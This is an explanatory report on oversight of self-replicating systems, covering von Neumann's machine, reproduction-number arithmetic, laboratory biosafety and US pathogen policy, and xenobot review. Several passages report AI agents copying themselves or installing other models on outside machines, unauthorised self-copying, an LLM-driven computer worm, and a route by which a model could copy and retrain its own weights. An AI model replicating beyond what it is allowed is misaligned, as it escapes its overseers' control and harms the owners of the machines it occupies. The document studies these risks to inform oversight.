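# Oversight norms for AI-designed systems that can replicate themselves

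## What is a self-replicating system, and why does copying make oversight harder?

A self-replicating system, or replicator, is anything that brings about further working copies of itself. Examples include living cells, viruses and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a user's help. Artificial intelligence has recently led to new replicators in two ways. Algorithms have designed some, including xenobots, which are small clusters of living frog cells. AI models with control of a computer have also, in tests, set up working copies of themselves on other machines. Biology already has rules for research on things that multiply, and software security has looser ones. How well those rules fit the newer replicators depends a good deal on what a replicator needs and how it spreads.

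### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the classic analysis of self-replication in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The lecture starts from the fact that living things reproduce without getting simpler, and that some lineages have become more complicated over long stretches of evolution. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of the product, plus the equipment to carry out that description, so the product should be simpler than its maker.

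Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where many loose parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds, float around. The machine has three units. A constructor builds whatever an instruction describes. A copier duplicates any instruction without interpreting it. A controller has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the machine builds a second set of all three and adds a copy of the instruction, producing a machine exactly like itself.

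Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its instruction twice. It follows the instruction to build the offspring's machinery, and it copies the instruction into the offspring. The instruction therefore has to describe only the machinery. If it also had to describe itself in full, it would need a description of that description, and so on without end. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) identify this copying step as central to the design.

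Five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann remarked that the instruction functions roughly like a gene. The comparison has held up well. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) compares the constructor to the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the proteins that switch genes on and off, and the instruction to DNA.

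Taylor and Dorin write in *Self-Reproducing Machines* that "no system is truly self-reproducing", because copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. So a replicator needs a description of itself, a mechanism that builds the copy, and raw material or a host. How much each contributes varies a lot from case to case.

| Replicator | Description | Builder | What the surroundings supply |
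|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial cell | DNA | The cell's own ribosomes and enzymes | Nutrients and energy |
| Xenobot | None for its shape | The parent's movement and the stickiness of cells | Loose frog cells in a dish |
| Self-copying robot | Design files and a control program | An arm, printer or assembly station | Ready-made modules, or raw material and power |
| Computer worm | Its own code | The same code, running on the host | Vulnerable machines |
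| AI model | A file of numbers, plus supporting software | The model, acting through a computer | Machines powerful enough to run it |

Xenobots differ from the other examples because no part of their frog DNA encodes the shape that the algorithm chose. A reviewer who read only the DNA would find a frog genome and no sign of the design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a scale from replicators that carry explicit instructions for copying to replicators that rely on the physical laws around them for copying, and xenobots sit near the second end.

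Most robots that have copied themselves did so from complex prefabricated modules, which Ellery would call self-assembly rather than self-replication. That objection is fair, but the more a replicator depends on supplied parts, the easier it is to stop. Ellery's own design for a self-copying factory on the Moon relies on salt from Earth so that people could halt the copying by withholding it.

### What counts as a copy of an AI model

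A trained AI model consists of its model weights, the numbers set during training. With suitable software, the weights are enough to run the model, but in storage they do nothing. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner making the same point about chromosomes, that the DNA holds a description of the builder but is not the builder.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, so duplicating a file is not enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the weights, the application code and the software environment to arrive together and function. Air and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, look for a replica that answers requests. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply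 the strictest test, counting a new system only if it can help to add further systems. This test is the closest to von Neumann's and the one that matters for spread, because replication stops at a copy that cannot help to produce others.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers, so guarding the description is a real barrier. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The description is then already public, and oversight can intervene only at the builder and the host. A closed model can also install an open-weight one. In the runs by Air and colleagues, agents using Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of themselves. Strictly speaking, that is not self-replication, though the distinction would matter little to the owner of the machine.

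### Designed, copying, evolving

A system can be designed by an algorithm, be an AI system that copies itself, or produce copies that vary and so can evolve. These properties can occur separately, but people often treat them as one.

An AI-designed replicator is a self-replicating system whose form or code came from an algorithm instead of a human designer. An algorithm can also design systems that cannot copy themselves. *Toward Growing Robots* (Del Dottore, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Lipson and Pollack used evolutionary software to choose the bodies and controllers of simple robots. A commercial 3D printer made the parts, and people assembled them and added the motors. The robots could not reproduce. Nor does a replicator have to be AI-designed, since people write ordinary computer worms.

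*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) illustrates all of these distinctions. Claude Opus 5.5, a large AI model, wrote the code for very small language models that reproduce inside a sealed environment, but it did not copy itself. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error among the rest was fatal. When Hintze lengthened the code with text that had no function, a harmless error appeared, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

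Von Neumann had anticipated both outcomes. Random changes to the instruction are usually lethal. But if the instruction also tells the machine to make an extra product, a change in that part alters only the product, and the altered machine can still copy itself.

Evolution needs inherited variation, and copying a weight file produces none because the copy is exact. Hintze therefore argues that a model that spreads this way replicates without evolving.

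In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" settings, where people choose the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection comes from the open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cited AI systems that had already copied themselves without authorisation. They granted that this copying was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argued that it opens the way to the ecosystem setting.

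Present evidence favors Boudry on the narrow point, because AI systems have so far made mostly exact copies of themselves. But the step from exact to varied copying may be small. Hintze describes a route that needs few resources and that nobody in that study tested, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on inherited and altered data. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can do little with the breeder and ecosystem labels until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. Exact copies can also multiply as fast as varied ones, so much of the oversight problem arises without any evolution.

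### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for disease. If one replicator gets out, the first generation has R copies on average, the second R², the third R³. When R is below 1 these numbers shrink and their sum is finite:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

A single release yields a total of 2 copies at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, including the original. Because the total rises steeply as R approaches 1, a small error in measuring R can cause a large error in the predicted total. A laboratory that estimates R at 0.9, give or take 0.15, has not ruled out unlimited growth, since R could be above 1.

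When R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1, the total number of copies keeps growing until hosts or materials run short. At R = 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58 copies, and the total through that generation is about 171.

These are averages, and single releases vary widely around them. If each copy makes 1.5 new copies on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent chance events), about 42 per cent of single releases die out by themselves. The share is higher when a few copies do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found this pattern in an infection passing among AI agents. One escape that died out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

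R also doesn't measure how fast copies spread. A computer worm and a slow-growing organism might both have an R of 1.5, even if a generation takes minutes for the worm and weeks for the organism. How quickly responders must act depends on the doubling time. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it doubles ten times in 30 days, growing about a thousandfold. A team that takes six days to agree on a plan then faces four times as many copies as when it started.

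R depends on the replicator's surroundings as well as the replicator itself. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, and cumulative infections grew roughly linearly. Crawley and Tanaka describe a way for R to rise. In their model, each AI system tries once per interval to add more systems. If *q* is the chance of success, *κ* is the average number added after a success, and *μ* is the fraction of systems lost in each interval, then a system lasts 1/*μ* intervals on average and R = *κq*/*μ*. The population grows only if *q* exceeds *μ*/*κ*.

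If the systems cooperate, their chance of success can rise with their number. With *κ* = 2 and *μ* = 0.25, a small group that succeeds one time in ten has an R of 0.8 and shrinks, while a large group of the same systems that succeeds one time in five has an R of 1.6 and grows. Ecologists call this kind of size threshold a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes, for instance, that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. The model still gives testers a reason for caution, because a trial with a handful of agents can correctly show a system declining when it would spread at scale.

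### What copying changes for oversight

Many safety rules tie precautions to quantity, since a litre of solvent is less dangerous than a tanker of it. But for a replicator with R above 1, the size of the release mostly affects how soon the outbreak reaches a given size. If the number of copies doubles every three days, releasing a thousand copies instead of one gives the outbreak a head start of about a month.

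Copies are also hard to recall, because nobody keeps a list of where they have gone and switching off the original does not stop the rest. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studied a worm that uses a language model to choose what to do at each machine. The paper, which tested the worm on an isolated network, attributes its resilience to the lack of a single point of failure.

To shrink an outbreak, responders have to push R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below 1. This means preventing more than 1 − 1/R of new copies, which is more than a third when R is 1.5 and more than two thirds when it is 3. They do not have to catch every copy at once, though a few survivors can restart the outbreak if responders ease off. Hintze expects that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because such models need so much storage and computing power,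 but adds that better hardware or algorithms may change this.

It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a tenth-generation copy. The designer, the person who released the first copy and the owner of the machine or land where a later copy turns up may not know one another, and the owner may not know that the copy exists. If copies vary, the one that does the damage may do something that nobody designed, as with von Neumann's altered by-product.

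Oversight of replicators involves four tasks: review before the work, containment during it, decisions about publication, and response after an escape. Reviewers have to estimate what R would be outside the laboratory, where hosts and materials differ from those inside. Containment means the physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a replicator where people are studying it; Hintze's small models, for example, had no network access. A replicator can also have built-in containment, such as the dependence on imported salt. Decisions about publication matter more for digital replicators than for living ones, because a program's published code may be the whole replicator, while turning a published genome into an organism still requires a laboratory. Responders have to act before anyone knows how many copies exist, and each doubling before they act makes the response harder.

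## How does biology review and contain things that reproduce?

Laboratories that grow microbes decide on most precautions before an experiment begins, because an escaped culture may be impossible to recover. In the United States, scientists classify the organism, consider what they plan to do with it and choose a laboratory with matching precautions. Many experiments then need approval from a local committee. The main rules are the NIH Guidelines, first issued in 1976 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's chief funder of biomedical research.

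### From risk group to biosafety level

Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups by how badly they harm people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Risk Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Organisms in Groups 3 and 4 can kill, and treatment may exist for Group 3 but usually does not for Group 4. An engineered organism starts in its parent's group, and the investigator then assesses whether the change makes it more or less dangerous.

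The biosafety level often matches the organism's risk group number, but it also depends on the planned procedures. Spraying, grinding, injecting animals and growing large volumes all make people more likely to be exposed to a microbe. HIV is in Risk Group 3, for example, but laboratories may handle patients' blood samples at biosafety level 2 and move to level 3 when they concentrate the virus or grow it in bulk.

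| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory bacteria | Handwashing, no food or drink, surfaces that staff can disinfect |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, specific training, a ventilated cabinet for steps that may create spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, all open handling inside a cabinet |
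| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, decontamination of everything that leaves |

These precautions make a first release less likely, but they do not change the reproduction number, R, after an organism escapes. The risk groups also track R only loosely. One person with measles can infect 12 or more others in a population without immunity, yet measles is in Group 2, partly because a good vaccine exists. The tularaemia bacterium is in Group 3 even though it does not pass from person to person. The system developed around protecting laboratory workers, for whom the severity of a disease matters more than how easily it spreads.

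### What a biosafety committee decides

The NIH Guidelines require an institutional biosafety committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. The investigator describes the organism, the genetic change and the procedures. The committee checks the risk assessment, sets the containment level, looks at the facilities and the staff's training, and approves the work or asks for changes.

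Much routine work with harmless hosts is exempt, or researchers only have to notify the committee when they start. They need approval before engineering a disease-causing organism or growing more than ten litres of an engineered culture. A few experiments also need NIH's consent, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat the infection.

A committee must get NIH's approval before lowering the containment level and may not delegate a review to one member, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). Institutions have thirty days to report significant accidents, but must immediately report any possible exposure at level 3 or 4.

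The committee assesses whether people can do the work safely, but not whether they should do it at all. NIH now requires committees to publish their rosters and minutes. Laura Kahn, who writes on pandemics, told the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation that this was a good start, but that NIH also needed a way to weed out experiments whose risks outweigh their benefits.

### Asilomar and built-in containment

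The NIH Guidelines grew out of a voluntary pause by scientists. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. One kind would put new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Berg's group had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and no law backed the request, but laboratories appear to have followed it.

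In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They ended it for most experiments and agreed to match precautions to estimated risk, but kept deferring a short list of experiments that included work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The letter had started the pause before the meeting, although *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) credits the meeting with proposing it.

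They also agreed to use two kinds of containment together, physical and biological. Physical containment meant laboratory rooms, equipment and practices. Biological containment meant host bacteria too weak to survive in nature and DNA carriers that could not move into hardier hosts. Under the first NIH Guidelines, in 1976, a laboratory could use less of one kind if it used more of the other. For certain work with primate DNA, it could use either the strictest physical containment with a weakened host or the next strictest level with a host that had passed further tests.

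NIH required that no more than one in 100 million cells of the weakened hosts be able to maintain the inserted DNA under specified conditions outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might persist if someone poured it all down a drain, and about ten might persist from a spilled millilitre. Because some cells might persist, the rules still required physical barriers.

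Unlike a locked door, built-in containment goes wherever the organism goes. If the cells need a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies, R can be well above 1 in the flask and below 1 everywhere else. Ellery's salt-dependent lunar factory follows the same principle. The weakness is that a cell can mutate so that it no longer needs the nutrient and then multiply after an escape, so a host with several independent dependencies is safer than a host with one. The early weakened strains were also hard to work with. NIH relaxed many of its rules over the following years as researchers gained experience without causing the harms that Berg's group had feared.

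### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosafety" for protection against accidental exposure or release and "biosecurity" for protection against deliberate misuse. Dual-use review, which covers legitimate research whose results could also cause harm, falls largely under biosecurity. In 2007 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity listed seven kinds of result that should prompt such a review, including making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

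The hardest case for the list came four years later. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each produced an altered H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams argued that health authorities needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers as instructions.

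In December 2011 the advisory board made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full details to researchers who needed them, but no such system existed. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work. The halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised manuscript abroad.

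The board reviewed revised versions in March and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both without the cuts the board had first wanted. By the time the argument began, the viruses existed, the manuscripts had reached reviewers and Fouchier had spoken about the results at a conference, so withholding a few pages could have done little to prevent an accident and perhaps not much to prevent misuse.

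Later policies required review at an earlier stage. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to screen the research they funded for the seven kinds of result, if it involved any of 15 listed agents. A companion policy of September 2014 placed duties on institutions. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* explains that federally funded scientists who worked with the listed pathogens had to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that the list omitted SARS and MERS. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The freeze lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a separate review for such projects.

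### American policy since 2024

In May 2024 the White House merged the separate dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy. More studies would have needed special review, although *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Institutions spent a year preparing for the policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a biological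 agent more harmful.

The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new United States Government (2026) policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent, including those that harm only animals, plants or materials. Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes closely follow the advisory board's 2007 list, so results that once triggered a review can now rule out funding. Creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary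 life, also counts.

Projects that only *might* lead to one of the outcomes can still get money, after several steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it may, the scientist and an institutional panel of at least five experts analyze its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the work, they also write a plan to keep it out of the banned category.
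3. A single national review body advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The institution's panel checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If a funded project may have become banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognize and report it, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

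The audits and the national body partly address a complaint about the 2024 policy. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls, objected in *New USG DURC policy* that applicants wrote their own risk assessments, colleagues approved them, and the department that paid for the research made the national security judgement. Under the 2026 policy, the first two steps are still internal and the funding agencies set up the national body, but at least one reviewer is outside both the university and the grant programme.

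The line between banned and reviewable work depends on how likely an outcome is, and experts often disagree about that before an experiment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Agencies were supposed to settle such questions in guidance, but the policy sets the deadline at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH had set its own requirements.

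The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. The policy therefore applies to an AI-designed virus when a funded scientist proposes to make it, if the virus could meet the definition.

NIH is also rewriting the older biosafety rules. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the NIH Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including natural pathogens. The draft would loosen some controls by letting a single committee member approve specified lower-risk work and letting committees lower containment for Risk Group 2 organisms without asking NIH. It would tighten others by requiring institutions to post every incident report on a public website, even for accidents too minor to send to NIH. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

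The draft covers research only if it poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves pathogens, toxins or similar proteins, genetically modified cells or organisms, or anything containing them. Xenobots made from unmodified frog cells seem to fall outside it.

### Who has to comply

Most of these American duties are conditions of federal funding, but they also cover work that the funding doesn't pay for. The NIH Guidelines cover recombinant DNA work throughout an institution that receives NIH support for such research, whoever pays for the experiment. Under the July 2026 policy, institutions with federal life-science funding must screen all their life-science research and tell their main federal funder each year about any privately funded work in the two gain-of-function categories.

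A company or institute with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and warned that not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. The United States Government acknowledges in the policy that a ban covering everyone would require further legislation. In May 2024, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that that year's policy also gave the government no direct control over privately funded research. Boston University officials had earlier said that the rules did not cover a disputed study of theirs because it lacked federal funding. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* mentions this case alongside complaints about secrecy.

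Some laws, including export controls, apply regardless of who funds the work. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government. A few cities also have their own rules. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA that bound companies as well as universities.

Great Britain regulates the activity itself, whoever funds it. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 apply to universities, companies and private individuals. Users assess the risk with advice from a safety committee and place work with modified microbes in one of four classes. They must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, before they first use a site for such work. Each class 2 project also needs its own notification, and class 3 and 4 projects cannot start until the authorities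 consent. Inspectors can stop unsafe work, and a breach is a criminal offence. European Union law follows a similar pattern. If a start-up with private investors built a replicator that was a genetically modified microbe, the regulator in Britain would have to know before work began, while in most of the United States possibly nobody outside the company would know.

### What the accident record shows

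Nobody knows how often laboratories infect their staff, because no worldwide reporting system exists. The best recent count, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2023), draws on journals and news reports. It reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes from laboratories. About half of the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, which laboratories normally handle at level 2. These are minimum figures, and nobody can turn them into a rate or say whether level 3 is safer in practice than level 2 without knowing how many hours people worked with each organism.

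Individual cases show more clearly why containment fails. In Beijing in 2004, SARS spread from a virology institute after the disease had disappeared from the general population. Nine people fell ill, most of whom had never worked in the laboratory, and one died. Investigators suspected that a step meant to kill the virus had not worked. Ten years later, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead to lower-level laboratories. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none became ill. In both cases, the written rules required stricter rooms for live microbes, but people thought they were handling something harmless.

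Britain's wider legal coverage has not prevented failures either. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected livestock on nearby farms. The government department that licensed the site for the virus also inspected it and was a major customer of its research. A later review recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive.

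Counting incidents is also a poor measure of total risk, because a single one can outweigh all the others. The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Most of the escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found led to few or no further infections, but that record cannot rule out a rare release with R above 1.

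Critics who find the rules too burdensome point to the research that has been stopped. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should spend on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

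The accidents in Beijing, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and at Pirbright support Segal on ordinary biosafety. Testing and maintenance are the remedies for a failed inactivation step or a leaking drain, and a ban on enhancing pathogens would not have prevented any of the three accidents. The accidents are weaker evidence against restricting the few experiments that could give a virus an R above 1 in people. Even a well-run laboratory has some chance of letting such a virus escape, and a single escape might be enough to start an epidemic.

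## How were xenobots reviewed and contained?

A biosafety committee usually reviews an experiment because it uses engineered genes or a dangerous microbe. The xenobots that copied themselves in 2021 involved neither. They were clusters of ordinary cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, each about a millimetre across or less. Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin of Tufts University worked on the biology, and Sam Kriegman and Joshua Bongard worked on the design software, which ran at the University of Vermont. Their results give good reason to think the clusters could not have spread outside a laboratory, but there is much less public information about who checked this beforehand.

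### From moving to copying

The first xenobots could move but not reproduce. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests random designs in simulation, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. The team then built some of the winning designs from frog skin and heart muscle. Six xenobots built to one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They made much less progress when the researchers turned them upside down, so their shape mattered. Groups of xenobots also swept loose particles into piles.

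The sweeping led Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) to replace the particles with loose frog cells in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. Twelve parent clusters swam among about 60,000 of these cells and pushed some of them into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and, over five days, develop tiny beating hairs that let them swim too. No offspring formed in dishes without parents. "Kinematic" means that the parents copied themselves by moving material around, whereas other animals reproduce by growth.

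Left alone, the parent cells form spheres. Spherical parents produced one generation of offspring in four trials and two generations in a fifth. The team then used the algorithm to look for a parent shape that would produce more generations, and the algorithm found one like a C with a narrow mouth. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced 2, 3 and 4 generations, an average of 3 compared with 1.2 for the spheres. A fungal infection cut short the trial that reached only 2.

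There were only eight trials, and the density of loose cells varied between them. For both shapes, the longest run was the one with the most cells. But C-shaped parents produced three generations at less than half the density at which the best spheres produced two, so the shape probably helped.

The offspring did not inherit the C shape, however. They were spheres, like the offspring of spherical parents, but larger, and larger offspring completed more rounds of replication. The algorithm's design therefore existed only in the first generation, which the researchers had sculpted by hand, so xenobots are AI-designed replicators in a rather weak sense.

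### What stopped the copying

At every round, researchers had to move the 12 largest offspring to a clean dish and give them a fresh supply of loose cells from about 30 frog embryos. Each new round started with 12 offspring from the previous one, so the reproduction number, R, was apparently at least 1 in the dish while the process continued. In a pond, R would be essentially zero because loose embryonic frog cells do not collect there in useful numbers.

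Even with fresh cells, the spheres produced fewer and smaller offspring each time, until the last were too small to swim. Each xenobot also broke down after 10 to 14 days, when it had used up the energy from the egg. In 2020, Kriegman and colleagues called this limited lifespan a safety feature, as long as nobody engineered the cells' metabolism to extend it. Nobody had done so in 2021, and the cells' genes were unmodified.

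The need for loose cells was a more important barrier to xenobots' replication than their short lives. A round of copying took about a week, so a xenobot had time to leave offspring before it died.

Xenobots cannot feed or make new clusters by growth, which makes their built-in containment unusually strong. Bacteria can mutate so that they no longer need a nutrient, but a single mutation seems unlikely to give a xenobot either ability.

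### What review is on record

Both papers report approval from the Tufts committee that oversees animal research, under protocol M2017-53 for the 2020 work and M2020-35 for the 2021. Such committees protect the welfare of laboratory animals, in this case the frogs that supplied the embryos. They do not normally consider whether something made from an animal's cells could spread. Neither paper's main text mentions a biosafety committee, an ethics panel or a biosafety level.

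A University of Vermont press release (2021) stated that the replicating xenobots were confined to the laboratory, that they were "easily extinguished", and that ethics experts at the institutional, state and federal levels had vetted them. The 2021 paper supports the first two points, since the experiments took place in dishes and the researchers could stop the copying by withholding cells.

The claim about vetting is harder to assess because the university did not name the experts, say when they met or cite any document. The institutional experts might have been members of the animal-care committee, and the federal ones might have come from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which helped pay for the work. Both are guesses, and there is no obvious candidate for the state experts. The reviews may well have taken place, but the papers and the press release do not show what the reviewers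 read, whether they considered replication or whether they set any conditions.

Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher and ethicist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, had approached Levin and begun working with the team. In an interview with Agapakis (2020), she described scientists stopping by to ask whether an idea seemed weird or crossed a line. Such conversations can catch a problem while a plan is still easy to change. But an informal adviser cannot refuse permission, and the advice usually leaves no record for outsiders to examine.

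In the same interview, sixteen months before the replication paper appeared, Lunshof said that giving xenobots the ability to reproduce "will require extensive multidisciplinary deliberation". The paper does not mention any such deliberation. This may be because the team did not think it had engineered reproduction, since spheres made copies spontaneously once they had loose cells to push around. But the team deliberately searched for a shape that would sustain more generations, and that would have been a natural time for the discussion.

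### Where the rules draw the line

If there was no biosafety review, the team may still not have broken any rule. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which sets conditions for its grants, requires committees to review "experiments involving recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules". The 2021 team rearranged cells without adding any nucleic acids (DNA or RNA), so the requirement does not seem to apply. Frog cells are also not on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Britain's contained-use regulations, too, apply to genetic modification.

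The 2020 xenobots could not reproduce, but they came closer to needing review than the later ones that could. To make some of them, the team injected embryos with synthetic messenger RNA, a short-lived molecule that cells use as a template for making proteins. One type suppressed the beating hairs, so that only muscle would move the cluster, and the other made the heart cells glow. The NIH Guidelines address this kind of work but exempt most synthetic molecules that can neither copy themselves nor enter a cell's DNA, so a committee would probably not have had to approve it.

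NIH has recognized that this trigger is too narrow. When it began rewriting the rules in September 2025, it said that oversight should address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids. Its August 2026 draft adds natural pathogens and other hazards, but still covers ordinary cells only if they "have been genetically modified" or contain one of those hazards. The draft counts adding a molecule that a cell can translate into protein as modification. The messenger RNA used in 2020 would meet that definition, but the research would also have to pose a potential risk to human health to be covered. The draft would not cover the copying xenobots, which were not genetically modified and contained none of the listed hazards.

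NIH's draft policy defines a "novel" organism as one that is deliberately designed and does not exist in nature, and gives organisms made with synthetic biology and AI as an example. Research on novel agents would need approval from NIH as well as the local committee if no containment level had been set for them. But the definition does not widen the policy's scope. A xenobot could fit the definition and still be outside the policy, because nobody had changed its genes and it could not make people ill.

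The gap probably made little practical difference to the 2021 experiments, because a committee would most likely have allowed them at biosafety level 1, the lowest. But the same wording would also exclude a later version that lived for months or could find its own building material, as long as researchers made it by rearranging unmodified cells and it posed no risk to human health. The draft also leaves out deliberate release into the environment, where some of the proposed uses would take place.

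### Whether it counts as reproduction

Some developmental biologists think a spherical xenobot is an animal cap under a new name. The animal cap is a patch of tissue that they have removed from frog embryos for decades, and they have known that it can round up, grow beating hairs and swim. They also think that pushing cells into a heap is very different from reproducing.

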